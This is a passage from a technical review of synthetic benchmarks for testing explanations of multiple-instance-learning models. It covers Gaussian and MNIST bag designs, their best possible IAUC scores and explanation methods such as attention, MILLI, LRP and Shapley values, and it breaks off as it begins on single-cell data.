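Each pair of means lies 2 standard deviations apart. The distance from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$ is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ differ only in the first number, by 2. The populations therefore overlap considerably, and even the best possible rule for guessing whether a single instance came from population 0 or population 1 would be wrong 16 percent of the time.

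The networks are tiny, with hidden layers of 2, 4 or 8 units, an attention component of 1 to 8 units, and an encoder of zero to two layers. For the digit images, the hidden layers have up to 64 units. Small networks train quickly, so Haab and colleagues could search 1,296 combinations of network size and training settings for each Gaussian task, with five random starts for each.

### The best possible IAUC

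Haab and colleagues do not report a ceiling on IAUC for these bags, so the two calculations below are this report's own. Both rely on a theorem in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* that no scoring rule has a higher ROC curve, at any point, than one that ranks items by their likelihood ratio. Here, that ratio is an instance's probability density under the key population divided by its density under population 0. Ranking by this ratio therefore gives the highest possible IAUC.

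For OR, the calculation takes four steps.

1. Write $x_1, \dots, x_4$ for the four numbers of one instance. The normalising constants of the two densities cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \mu_0\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \mu_1\rVert^2\Big) = \exp(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 2).$$

2. This ratio rises with the sum $t = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4$, so the best ranking simply orders the instances by $t$.
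3. The sum of four independent numbers with variance 1 has variance 4. Its mean is 4 for a key instance and 0 for any other.
4. The IAUC is the probability that a random key instance has a higher sum than a random non-key instance. The difference between the two sums is normal with mean 4 and variance $4 + 4 = 8$, so

$$\text{IAUC}_{\max} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{8}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.92,$$

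where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For any two populations of this kind at a distance $d$, the ceiling is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$.

The limit applies to the average over many bags, but a single bag can score slightly higher by luck. Looking at the rest of the bag does not help, because the instances are drawn independently.

AND has two key populations, which are equally common. The density of a key instance is therefore the average of the two densities, and the likelihood ratio becomes

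$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}p_1(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2(x)}{p_0(x)} = e^{\,x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 2}\cosh(x_1).$$

The last three numbers are higher on average in both key populations, so their sum can be used directly. The first number is higher in one population and lower in the other, so only its distance from zero matters. Integrating numerically over pairs of instances gives a ceiling of about 0.90.

The same ceiling of 0.90 applies to XOR if half of the positive bags contain population 1, the other half contain population 2, and the method scores each instance independently of the others. A method that first identified which population was present could use the best ranking for that population and reach 0.92. The attention model of Ilse and colleagues can't do this because it computes each instance's raw score from that instance alone, and the softmax preserves the order of those scores.

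Even the smallest networks could come close to these ceilings. Suppose the attention component has a single unit and works directly on the four numbers. Its raw score is $w\tanh(v^\top x)$, which ranks the instances by $v^\top x$ when $w$ is positive, because tanh is increasing. Setting $v = (1,1,1,1)$ gives the best possible ranking for OR. For AND, the best weighted sum ignores the first number and reaches about 0.89. A weighted sum that picks out population 1 but can't tell population 2 from population 0 still reaches 0.69. The trained models of Haab and colleagues averaged 0.75 for OR and 0.59 for AND, so neither the overlap nor the size of the networks accounts for the shortfall. A more likely cause is that a plain average of 250 vectors is almost enough to classify the bag, so focusing the attention would improve the classification very little during training.

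### A signal spread over neighbouring instances

The order of the instances carries no information in the bags of Haab and colleagues, but it does in a CT scan, where a bleed visible in one slice usually continues into the next. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2025) introduces a Gaussian benchmark called Shifted Mean MIL for data in which order matters.

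1. It picks the bag label, positive or negative, with equal probability.
2. It picks a number of instances $S$ between 15 and 45.
3. It fills every instance with 768 features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number 768 matches the output of a widely used image encoder.
4. If the bag is positive, it picks three adjacent instances at random and redraws one particular feature in each of them from a normal distribution with mean 2. This feature is the same in every bag, and the other 767 are pure noise.

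A single instance is weak evidence here. A shifted value has a 16 percent chance of lying closer to 0 than to 2, and an ordinary value has the same chance of lying closer to 2. A positive bag of 30 therefore has about four ordinary instances that look shifted, along with two or three that really are. Averaging three neighbours reduces the chance of error to about 4 percent, so a good classifier has to detect a run of high values.

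Because the generator is known, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that a bag is positive. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes call this the Bayes estimator, and no classifier can do better on average. The three shifted instances could start at any of $S - 2$ positions, so the formula averages over all of them. Let $h_j$ be the informative feature of instance $j$, and $T_u = h_u + h_{u+1} + h_{u+2}$ the sum over the window that starts at $u$. The noise features cancel, and with these settings the formula reduces to

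$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{S-2}\sum_{u=1}^{S-2} e^{\,2T_u - 6}, \qquad P(\text{positive} \mid \text{bag}) = \frac{\Lambda}{1 + \Lambda}.$$

Suppose the informative feature in a bag of 30 instances is exactly 2 in three adjacent instances near the middle and 0 everywhere else. The window over all three has $T_u = 6$ and contributes $e^6 \approx 403$, more than all the other terms in the sum combined, and the probability that the bag is positive is 94 percent. If the same three values are scattered far apart, no window has a sum above 2 and the probability is 4 percent. Mean pooling, which averages the instance vectors, gives the same result for both bags. Ordinary attention does too, because it processes each instance separately and ignores the order.

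Harvey and colleagues trained several models on up to 10,000 bags and tested them on 1,000 more, measuring the area under the ROC curve for classifying bags (bag AUC). With 10,000 training bags, maximum pooling, mean pooling and ordinary attention were all at least 0.04 below the Bayes estimator. TransMIL, a transformer designed to handle context by letting instances exchange information, was at least 0.03 below at every training size. The best model, which smooths the vectors of neighbouring instances before applying attention, came within 0.014 of the Bayes estimator (95 percent confidence interval 0.007 to 0.022). The task is harder with a smaller shift. With a shift of 1 and 400 training bags, the smoothed model was roughly 0.1 below the best possible score.

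A gap like this could mean that a model cannot represent the right rule, or that training fails to find it. To find out which, the researchers set TransMIL's weights by hand, using their knowledge of the generator. The resulting model nearly matched the Bayes estimator, so the architecture can express a nearly optimal rule, and they conclude that training is the main limitation. They suspect that better regularisation would help. Changing the architecture can also help, since adding a layer that combines neighbouring instances improved ordinary attention.

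The comparison is slightly unfair to the trained model, because the Bayes estimator and the hand-set weights are both built with knowledge of which of the 768 features matters. But that feature should not be hard to find. Its average over a bag is about 0.2 higher in positive bags, with a typical random variation of 0.18, so the difference is unmistakable over 10,000 bags. Learning to combine neighbours while giving almost no weight to the 767 noise features is presumably harder.

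### Locating the shifted instances

These scores all measure bag predictions, so they do not show whether a model's attention falls on the shifted instances. The generator sets which three instances are shifted, so it can supply the hidden labels needed to test this, but the builder also needs a ceiling for the IAUC. The shift is 2 standard deviations, so the ceiling for a method that scores each instance by itself is again $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.92$. A method that uses the neighbours can do better, so the true ceiling depends on the probability that each instance was shifted given the whole bag.

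Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, worked out this probability. In the notation above, for a positive bag it is

$$P(j \text{ shifted} \mid \text{bag}) = \frac{\sum_{u \,:\, j \text{ in window } u} e^{\,2T_u}}{\sum_{u} e^{\,2T_u}}.$$

The numerator covers the windows that include instance $j$, and the denominator covers all windows. In the bag with three adjacent 2s, the middle 2 gets a probability of more than 99 percent and the outer two get 98 percent. The ordinary instances on either side of the run get about 2 percent.

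They applied the idea to a harder version of the benchmark. Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026) had matched this version to a large collection of head CT scans in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*. Each bag has 20 to 60 instances. In a positive bag, 12 adjacent instances are shifted, which is the average number of consecutive slices with bleeding in the real scans. The shift is only 0.5, so no single instance is strong evidence that a bag is positive. With 10,000 training bags, the scores were as follows.

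| Method | Bag AUC | IAUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.810 | 0.884 |
| Mean pooling | 0.752 | 0.500 |
| Ordinary attention | 0.751 | 0.546 |
| Attention with smoothing | 0.771 | 0.693 |
| TransMIL | 0.763 | 0.593 |
| TransMIL with guided attention | 0.766 | 0.706 |
| Position only | not applicable | 0.689 |

Ordinary attention is 0.06 below the best possible bag AUC but 0.34 below the best possible IAUC. Most of the second gap is due to the architecture, which scores each instance separately. With a shift of 0.5, such a method cannot exceed an IAUC of $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.64$. Ordinary attention gets about a third of the way from chance to this limit. A reader who compared it only with the best possible IAUC might blame training for most of the gap.

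The position-only baseline ignores the features and gives the highest scores to the instances in the middle of the list. This works because a randomly placed run of 12 key instances covers the middle more often than the ends, and in a bag of 20 it always includes the four central instances. Only two of the trained models in the table beat this baseline, and only slightly, although their scores varied a good deal between repetitions. Anyone who builds a benchmark with key instances in runs should always report this baseline's score, because otherwise an IAUC of 0.69 looks like evidence that the model has found the signal.

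### Exact Shapley values for single features

Gaussian data can also provide known answers for explanations that score the features of an ordinary input rather than the instances in a bag. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) released XAI-Bench, a library for this purpose, in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. Its main use is to calculate the Shapley values that methods such as SHAP approximate.

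A Shapley value measures how much learning a feature's value changes the model's expected output, averaged over all orders in which the features could be revealed. Calculating it requires the expected output given every possible subset of the features, which depends on how the unknown features are distributed given the known ones. A formula gives this distribution when the data are Gaussian, whereas with real data it has to be estimated from cases that share the known values, and there may be few or none.

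Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and the model's output is simply $x_1$. The model does not use $x_2$ at all. For an input where both features equal 1, the expected output depends on what is known:

| Known features | Expected output, correlation respected | Expected output, features treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
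| $x_2$ only | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The 0.8 comes from the distribution of the first feature given $x_2$, which is normal with mean $\rho x_2$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. Each feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the expected output over the two orders in which the features can be revealed. Revealing $x_1$ raises the expected output by 1 if it comes first and by 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is 0.6. For $x_2$, the increases are 0.8 and 0, so its value is 0.4. If the features are treated as independent, the values are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

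Both sets of values are exact, but 1 and 0 describe what the model computes, while 0.6 and 0.4 describe what each feature reveals about the output. Liu and colleagues recommend the independent version for explaining why a model denied a loan, and the correlated version for studying which genes drive a response to a drug. One of the principles that define the Shapley value is that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, as Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*. The value of 0.4 does not violate this principle, because learning $x_2$ changes the expected output. But a feature's Shapley value is ambiguous until the user specifies the version. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two versions can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated.

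For larger problems, XAI-Bench splits the features into a known group with values $x_K$ and an unknown group $U$. The unknown features then follow a normal distribution with mean and covariance

$$\mu_U + \Sigma_{UK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}(x_K - \mu_K), \qquad \Sigma_{UU} - \Sigma_{UK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}\Sigma_{KU},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the features. The paper prints a plus sign in the second formula, where anyone rebuilding the benchmark needs the minus. For a neural network, the distribution is exact but the expected output usually isn't, because the builder has to draw samples and average the network's outputs. The number of subsets also doubles with every added feature, so the method suits a dozen features better than the 768 of Shifted Mean MIL.

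In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on features with a correlation of 0.5 and compared several explanation methods with the calculated Shapley values. SHAPR, a variant of SHAP designed for dependent features, had a correlation of 0.93 with those values, compared with 0.81 for SHAP, which assumes independence, and 0.71 for LIME. Some methods that allow for dependence fit a Gaussian model to the features, and Gaussian test data may make these methods look more accurate than they would on other data.

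A different measure can reverse the ranking. The breakDown method had the worst correlation with the Shapley values, at −0.13, but the highest monotonicity, which measures whether features have effects in the order that their scores imply. Its monotonicity of 0.56 deserves little weight, because random scores got 0.53.

Correlation between features generally made explanations worse. One test on linear data measured how well the importance a method assigned to each feature matched the effect of removing that feature. Most methods scored above 0.9 when features were independent, but at a correlation of 0.99, LIME's score fell by as much as 90 percent.

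*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that correlation also makes explanations unstable. The experiment used 20 Gaussian features in four groups of five, and 50 models per setting that differed only in their random seed. When features within a group had a correlation of 0.9, two models disagreed about the order of features in the same group 48 percent of the time, which is close to chance. They disagreed about features from different groups less than 2 percent of the time. If two features carry nearly the same information, two models can rely on different ones, and correct explanations of those models will then differ.

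The known answer in XAI-Bench therefore describes the trained model rather than the labelling rule. XAI-Bench measures faithfulness, as the perturbation test does, and it uses a chosen definition of importance to do so.

With Gaussian data, a benchmark designer can also give features more specialised roles. In *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), a model predicts four quantities and its uncertainty about them. One of its four features affects only the predicted averages, so an explanation of the uncertainty should give it no credit. Another affects only the correlations between the predicted quantities. The four features form only 16 subsets, and the researchers evaluate all of them.

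### What Gaussian data leave out

These benchmarks barely test the encoder. In the bags of Haab and colleagues, the four raw numbers are themselves the evidence, and adding them up gives the best ranking for OR. Shifted Mean MIL starts from vectors that stand in for an encoder's output. In an image, by contrast, no single pixel distinguishes a 3 from an 8, so the model must learn a useful representation and an attention pattern at the same time, from bag labels alone.

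Gaussian populations also lack the natural variation of real cells. Each population is a single round cloud whose members differ only by independent noise, whereas real cells of one type can form subgroups and differ between patients and laboratory runs. A model could learn to recognise one common subgroup of the key cells and miss the rest, but a Gaussian design can't test for this because its populations have no subgroups.

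Liu and colleagues modelled their synthetic data on a real wine-quality dataset to make it more realistic. They measured how the dataset's 11 features vary together, generated Gaussian features with the same covariances, and labelled the results with a model based on the real wines. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the individual features differed from the real ones by 0.20 on average. The team considered this a good fit, but copying covariances preserves only linear relationships between pairs of features, so skewed distributions and separate clusters are lost.

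The builder of a Gaussian benchmark chooses how much the populations overlap. Haab and colleagues give no reason for placing their means 2 standard deviations apart. The highest possible IAUC would be 0.76 at a distance of 1 standard deviation and 0.98 at 3. An IAUC of 0.75 would therefore be almost perfect at a distance of 1 but poor at 3, and the Gaussian design provides no basis for deciding which distance better resembles a tumour.

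Methods may perform differently on a benchmark and on real data even when the benchmark is matched to that data. Harvey and colleagues' guided attention adds a training penalty that pushes the weights towards a bell-shaped curve along the scan. On the head CT scans, it raised the IAUC of ordinary attention from 0.74 to 0.87, the best result of any method they trained. On Gaussian bags whose sizes and run lengths matched those of the scans, the same penalty left the IAUC at 0.54.

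## MNIST-based designs

With digit images, a model has to learn what each instance is as well as which instances matter. Ilse and colleagues introduced a benchmark of this kind, MNIST-bags, with their attention model. They filled each bag with random images of handwritten digits and labelled it positive if it contained at least one 9. They chose 9 because it is easy to mistake for 4 or 7.

The models were trained on 50 to 500 bags with an average of 10, 50 or 100 images each, and tested on 1,000 more bags. Attention helped most when training data were scarce. With 50 training bags of about 50 images, the attention model's bag AUC was 0.967, compared with 0.872 for a model that takes the maximum of the instance vectors and 0.841 for one that takes their plain average. With 500 training bags, all three scored between 0.995 and 0.997.

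A model that averages all instances equally can classify these bags almost perfectly, so bag accuracy can't show whether attention focuses on the 9s. Ilse and colleagues relied on example bags instead. In one bag of 13 images, the trained network gave high weights to all the 9s, and they concluded that attention worked as expected. A few examples can't show how often attention fails. Every MNIST image has a label, so they could have scored the weights over all the test bags, but they reported no such score.

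Haab and colleagues computed a score on bags of 250 digits. The 3 is a key instance in all their tasks, but the 9 is key only under AND and XOR. Under OR, it is one of nine irrelevant digits. The correct answer for the same image of a 9 therefore depends on the task, so an explanation method can't do well on all of them just by picking out a distinctive shape.

### What digits add to Gaussian vectors

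The main advantage of MNIST-based designs is that they test the encoder, which Gaussian vectors hardly do. Attention weights depend on the encoder's learned vectors, so a poor encoder can spoil the explanation. Some later digit benchmarks lose this advantage. Chraki and colleagues, for example, extract the image features with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

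Digit classes also overlap much less than the Gaussian populations do. The models of Early and colleagues classify about 97 percent of their four-class bags correctly, although each bag holds about 30 images and misclassifying a single digit can change the bag's predicted class. Such consequential errors must therefore occur only about once per thousand images. The highest possible IAUC on digits is then close to 1, compared with 0.92 for the Gaussian OR task. Haab and colleagues report an average IAUC for OR of 0.80 on digits and 0.75 on Gaussian vectors, but both are about 60 percent of the way from chance to the highest possible score.

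The few remaining errors come from ambiguous handwriting. A 4 with a closed top looks much like a 9, and a model may classify it as one. An explanation that then highlights the 4 is faithful to the model, but it counts as a mistake under the hidden labels. Gaussian overlap causes the same problem, but a researcher can usually tell a misclassified digit from a bad explanation by looking at the image, which isn't possible with four decimal numbers.

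### Four classes of bag

In MNIST-bags, an explanation only has to find the relevant images, because every 9 supports the positive class. Early and colleagues made the task harder by using four classes (8 only, 9 only, both or neither), so an explanation also has to show which class each image supports. They trained each of four types of model ten times on 2,500 bags and compared the explanation methods on all of them.

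Early and colleagues' surrogate method, MILLI, differs from LIME and SHAP in how it chooses and weights subsets of the bag. LIME and SHAP weight a subset by its size alone. Early and colleagues object that size is a poor guide, because removing ten irrelevant digits may leave the prediction unchanged, while removing the only 8 changes the class. MILLI takes account of which images are in the subset.

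1. It scores each image with Single and ranks the $k$ images from $r = 0$ (highest score) downwards.
2. It builds each subset by deciding separately for every image whether to include it. With the settings used for digits, the probability of including the image at rank $r$ is

$$p(r) = 1 - \alpha - (1 - 2\alpha)\Big(1 - \frac{r}{k}\Big)e^{-\beta r}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05,\ \beta = 0.01.$$

3. It runs the model on 150 such subsets.
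4. It fits a linear regression to the results, weighting each subset by the average of $p(r)$ over the images it contains.

In a bag of 30, the top-ranked image has a 5 percent chance of inclusion in a subset, an image halfway down has 56 percent and the last one has 93 percent. An average subset holds about 16 images, most of them low in the ranking. Early and colleagues explain that the scheme includes important images less often because their large effects are easy to measure, while the small effects of the others take more samples to estimate. The scheme probably also helps when a bag contains several copies of a digit, such as three 8s. If each 8 is rarely included, a subset with one usually contains no other 8, so the effect of that 8 is visible.

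On the attention model, the methods scored as follows.

| Method | NDCG@n | Perturbation score (AOPC-R) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.750 | 0.002 |
| Single | 0.778 | 0.164 |
| One Removed | 0.809 | 0.143 |
| Mean of Single and One Removed | 0.816 | 0.183 |
| MILLI | 0.917 | 0.181 |

MILLI clearly ranks the top images best, but on the perturbation score, simply averaging Single and One Removed does as well. Early and colleagues attribute the difference to weighting, since NDCG@n gives more weight to the top of the list and the perturbation score weights all positions equally. MILLI's lead also seems to depend on interactions between instances. On patches of colon tissue, where one relevant cell is enough to decide the label, it scored below Single.

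Any method that gives one ranking for all classes would get a perturbation score about as low as attention's 0.002. Early and colleagues average the score over the four classes, whose probabilities always add up to one. If removing an image lowers the probability of "8 only" by 0.6, the probabilities of the other classes must rise by 0.6 in total. When the order of removal is the same for every class, these changes cancel exactly. Random orderings also average zero, so the difference between attention and random orderings is zero however well attention reflects the model. A perturbation test on the predicted class alone would be more informative.

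Attention's NDCG of 0.750 is also about what we would expect from weights that find every relevant image but carry no information about class. Suppose attention always ranks the 8s and 9s above all other digits, in no particular order. In a bag with 8s or 9s but not both, it gets a perfect score for every class that at least one image supports. In a bag with both, it gets a perfect score for the class "both", but its scores for "8 only" and "9 only" cancel out on average. The overall average across supported classes is 0.71 or 0.78, depending on whether classes or bags are weighted equally.

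Attention therefore seems to have found the relevant digits well here, and better than in the bags of Haab and colleagues. The share of key instances may explain the difference. Key instances make up 8 percent of the four-class bags on average, so a plain mean of 30 vectors dilutes the two or three that matter, and focusing on them should help classification. Focusing brings little benefit when half of the images are key. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also used different networks.

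### Evidence for and against a class

Hense and colleagues kept the four-class task under the name 4-Bags and added Pos-Neg and Adjacent Pairs, which represent two difficulties in pathology. Pos-Neg weighs 4s, 6s and 8s against 5s, 7s and 9s. It is modelled on cases such as survival prediction, where a strong immune response makes longer survival more likely and an aggressive tumour pattern makes it less likely. In Adjacent Pairs, the evidence depends on context, since a 4 matters only if the bag also contains a 3.

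Each model was trained 30 times per task. AttnMIL is the attention model of Ilse and colleagues with an extra gating step, and TransMIL is a transformer in which instances exchange information. The table gives the average two-sided score (AUPRC-2), which is high when supporting images rank first and refuting images last. "Gradient × input" multiplies each feature by the slope of the output at that point, without the averaging used in integrated gradients.

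| Method | 4-Bags: AttnMIL | 4-Bags: TransMIL | Pos-Neg: AttnMIL | Pos-Neg: TransMIL | Adjacent Pairs: AttnMIL | Adjacent Pairs: TransMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Single | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Gradient × input | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
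| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| *Bag AUC of the model* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Attention does worst on Pos-Neg, where it barely beats random scores. Six of the ten digits are relevant in that task, and most bags contain some from each group. A model that has to compare the groups must attend to both, so supporting and refuting images are mixed at the top of the ranking. On 4-Bags, most bags with any relevant digit contain only 8s or only 9s, so there is less mixing. Attention then ranks the supporting images first for some classes but the refuting images first for the others.

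Single does well on Pos-Neg because each digit counts the same way in every bag. An 8 alone makes a positive bag, and a 5 alone makes a negative one. A 0 alone also makes a negative bag, but the model presumably predicts this with less confidence than for a 5, and that small difference is enough to rank the two digits. On 4-Bags, an 8 alone belongs to the class "8 only", so Single gives it a low score for the class "both", even in a bag with a 9. Adjacent Pairs is harder still for Single because no digit makes a positive bag by itself. A 4 gets the same score whether or not the bag contains a 3, although it is evidence only when a 3 is present.

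The gradient methods' difficulties come more from the model than from the task. Gradient × input scores 0.72 on 4-Bags with AttnMIL but only 0.40 with TransMIL, although both models classify the bags perfectly. Hense and colleagues cite earlier work on "shattered" gradients, which change erratically from one input to the next in deep networks. Integrated gradients is less affected because it averages many gradients, and with AttnMIL it performs about as well as LRP.

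LRP avoids the problem by treating the attention weights as fixed numbers while it hands the score back. If $h_{kd}$ is feature $d$ of instance $k$, $a_k$ its attention weight and $z_d = \sum_i a_i h_{id}$ the same feature of the bag average, then the instance receives

$$R(h_{kd}) = \frac{a_k h_{kd}}{\sum_i a_i h_{id}}\, R(z_d).$$

When the final classifier is linear, $R(z_d)$ is $u_d z_d$, and summing over the features gives $a_k\,(u^\top h_k)$. This is what each instance adds to the model's score, and unlike the attention weight, it is signed. LRP's good results with AttnMIL are therefore not surprising. However, an instance can also affect the prediction by drawing attention away from others, which LRP does not capture because it holds the attention weights fixed.

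Hense and colleagues also tested Additive MIL, a model that is interpretable by design. It computes a score for each instance and sums the scores, so the explanation is exactly what the model computes. But the sum makes interactions hard to represent, and the model did not learn the Adjacent Pairs rule well, with a bag AUC of only 0.77. Its instance scores were 0.79, 0.68 and 0.71 on the three tasks, below LRP on both other models.

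The other models also learned Adjacent Pairs imperfectly, which makes every score in that column harder to interpret. An explanation that accurately reflects what a model with a bag AUC of 0.88 has learned will sometimes disagree with the hidden labels. The high chance level of 0.54 also makes the results look better than they are, since a score of 0.77 is only halfway between chance and a perfect score of 1.

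Hense and colleagues left MILLI out of this comparison because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of instances, which rules it out for tissue slides with up to 24,000 patches. It would have been feasible on bags of 30 digits. Early and colleagues didn't test LRP, and the two studies use different measures, so their results don't show whether MILLI or LRP is better on bags small enough for both. In each study, the method the researchers had proposed did best overall.

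### Learning a second set of weights

Chraki and colleagues tried to fix attention during training with their method CAR-MIL. Its second set of attention weights, which represents evidence against the prediction, comes from a component that shares the encoder and the classifier with the ordinary one. They call these weights "counterfactual". Training adds two terms to the usual classification loss:

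- One term falls as the ordinary weights give more evidence for the true class than the counterfactual weights do. If $\Delta_c$ is the difference between the two outputs for class $c$, and $y$ is the true class, the term is $\log\big(1 + \sum_{c \neq y} e^{\Delta_c - \Delta_y}\big)$.
- The other term is a penalty on the average difference between the two sets of raw attention scores. It keeps them close, so that a small shift of attention has to produce the change in the output.

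The comparison of CAR-MIL with ordinary attention used ten repetitions and scores out of 100. The last column below can be calculated approximately from the other two, because the two-sided score is the average of a supporting half and a refuting half.

| Task and method | Supporting images | Two-sided | Refuting images (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-Bags, ordinary attention | 86.8 | 53.1 | 19 |
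| 4-Bags, CAR-MIL | 86.8 | 89.7 | 93 |
| Adjacent Pairs, ordinary attention | 76.9 | 61.5 | 46 |
| Adjacent Pairs, CAR-MIL | 85.7 | 84.6 | 84 |

On 4-Bags, the two methods find supporting images equally well, so the whole improvement from 53.1 to 89.7 comes from the refuting half of the score. For ordinary attention, Chraki and colleagues score this half by reversing the ranking, which puts the irrelevant images first.

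A better baseline would use the ordinary weights for both halves without reversing them. In 4-Bags, no image refutes a bag's true class, so the refuting half has to come from the other classes, where the refuting images are again the 8s and 9s. An 8 or a 9 each supports two of the four classes and refutes the other two, so over all the classes, the sets of images to find are identical in the two halves. Ordinary attention would therefore score about 87 on each half and overall, only 3 points behind CAR-MIL. On Adjacent Pairs, the same reasoning gives about 77, which is 8 points behind.

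This baseline presents the same images as evidence for and against every class, so it contains no information about sign. A high two-sided score from two separate rankings therefore doesn't prove that a method can tell support from refutation. The penalty that keeps CAR-MIL's two sets of weights close may even push them toward highlighting the same images. The improvement on Adjacent Pairs is better evidence for the method, because the ordinary weights became better at finding supporting images there. The model also classified the bags better, with a bag AUC of 94.1 instead of 85.7.

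Chraki and colleagues didn't include LRP in their digit comparison, but the two studies can be roughly compared because their attention scores are almost identical. On 4-Bags, LRP with AttnMIL scored 0.91, slightly above CAR-MIL, and needed no change to training. On Adjacent Pairs, CAR-MIL scored 0.846, higher than LRP with AttnMIL (0.77) or TransMIL (0.81).

### A test at the level of pixels

Even a correct explanation may disagree with the hidden labels in these bags, because the model may have learned something other than the intended rule. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a digit benchmark, BlockMNIST, that largely avoids this problem. It scores single pixels instead of instances in a bag. Each image stacks two 28-by-28 blocks. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a fixed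 pattern, a square with lines across it, whatever the class. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or the bottom block.

The trained networks classified 99.99 percent of test images correctly. When Shah and colleagues blacked out the pattern, the predictions stayed the same on almost every image, so the models were relying on the digit. But when the researchers ranked the pixels by gradient size, the top-ranked pixels lay in both the digit block and the pattern block.

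A variant of the benchmark in which the digit was always in the top block suggests why. There, the gradients of the same types of network highlighted the digit and not the pattern. In the original version, the digit could also appear in the bottom block, so the network is sensitive to digit-like strokes there even when the digit is at the top. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because features that matter in other images appear in the explanation of this one.

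"Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?" also proves, in a simplified setting, that gradients can highlight places where the signal appears only in other inputs. The input has $d$ blocks, and the signal is in one of the first $d/2$, chosen at random. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large in all $d/2$ blocks that could hold the signal and zero in the rest. The gradient therefore can't locate the signal in a given input. In an experiment with ten single-number blocks, networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved as the theorem describes.

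One could object that the gradient is right, since drawing a 1 over the pattern might well change the prediction and the gradient reflects that sensitivity. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but they answer that people use these maps to find which parts of the existing image mattered. Someone who saw the pattern highlighted would conclude that the model relied on it, but the blackout test shows that it didn't. Their answer is convincing for that use, though the same map may be useful to someone who wants to know what could change the prediction.

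Leakage can be avoided, since networks trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the pixels had gradients that highlighted only the digit. Something similar to leakage may also affect bags. In a bag with no 8, turning a 0 into an 8 would change the class, so the gradient at the 0 can be large even though the 0 is irrelevant. This could partly explain the weak results of gradient × input on 4-Bags, but none of these studies tested it.

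### What digits leave out

Once the builder has decided which digits an MNIST bag may contain, each image is drawn independently, so its neighbours give no information about it. Patches of tissue, by contrast, come from a continuous structure. Hense and colleagues give the example of a benign growth and a cancer of the colon that can look alike in a single patch, so a pathologist needs the surrounding tissue to tell them apart. In Adjacent Pairs, a 3 changes whether a 4 matters, but the 4 is recognisable without it.

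MNIST classes are also unusually clear, since every image has one of ten labels that almost nobody would dispute. Cells have no such labels, so researchers usually group them by their measurements. The boundaries depend on the grouping method, and some cells lie between two types. A score of 0.9 on digits therefore doesn't measure how well an explanation method works when the correct label is uncertain.

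The interactions are also artificial. Like AND and XOR, these rules ignore how many copies of a digit the bag contains. Adjacent digits have no visible connection either, so a model has to memorise four arbitrary pairs. An image of an 8 looks the same whether or not the bag contains a 9, whereas a gene mutation in a tumour may alter the cancer cells, their surroundings and the healthy tissue together, leaving traces of the interaction in the individual instances.

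## Single-cell designs

Real cells have the subgroups, correlated features and doubtful labels that Gaussian vectors and digits lack. Haab and colleagues use cells from mass cytometry, a technique that measures a few dozen proteins in each of many thousands of cells. A laboratory stains the cells with antibodies, each of which binds to one protein and carries its own metal isotope. An instrument then vaporises the cells one at a time and counts the ions of each isotope. A high count means the cell contained a lot of the corresponding protein.

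Flow cytometry, an older technique, uses fluorescent dyes instead of metals. *Heterogeneity of triple negative breast cancer* explains that the dyes' colours overlap, which limits how many proteins a laboratory can measure at once. RNA sequencing covers thousands of genes per cell, but its data are sparse. *Single-Cell Profiling to Explore Immunological Heterogeneity of Tumor Microenvironment in Breast Cancer* contrasts this with mass cytometry, where researchers choose in advance a limited set of markers they have long experience with.

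Laboratory preparation turns a tumour sample into a bag of cells. Technicians mince the tissue, break it up into single cells and filter the suspension, which destroys all record of which cells were neighbours.

### The breast-tumour bags

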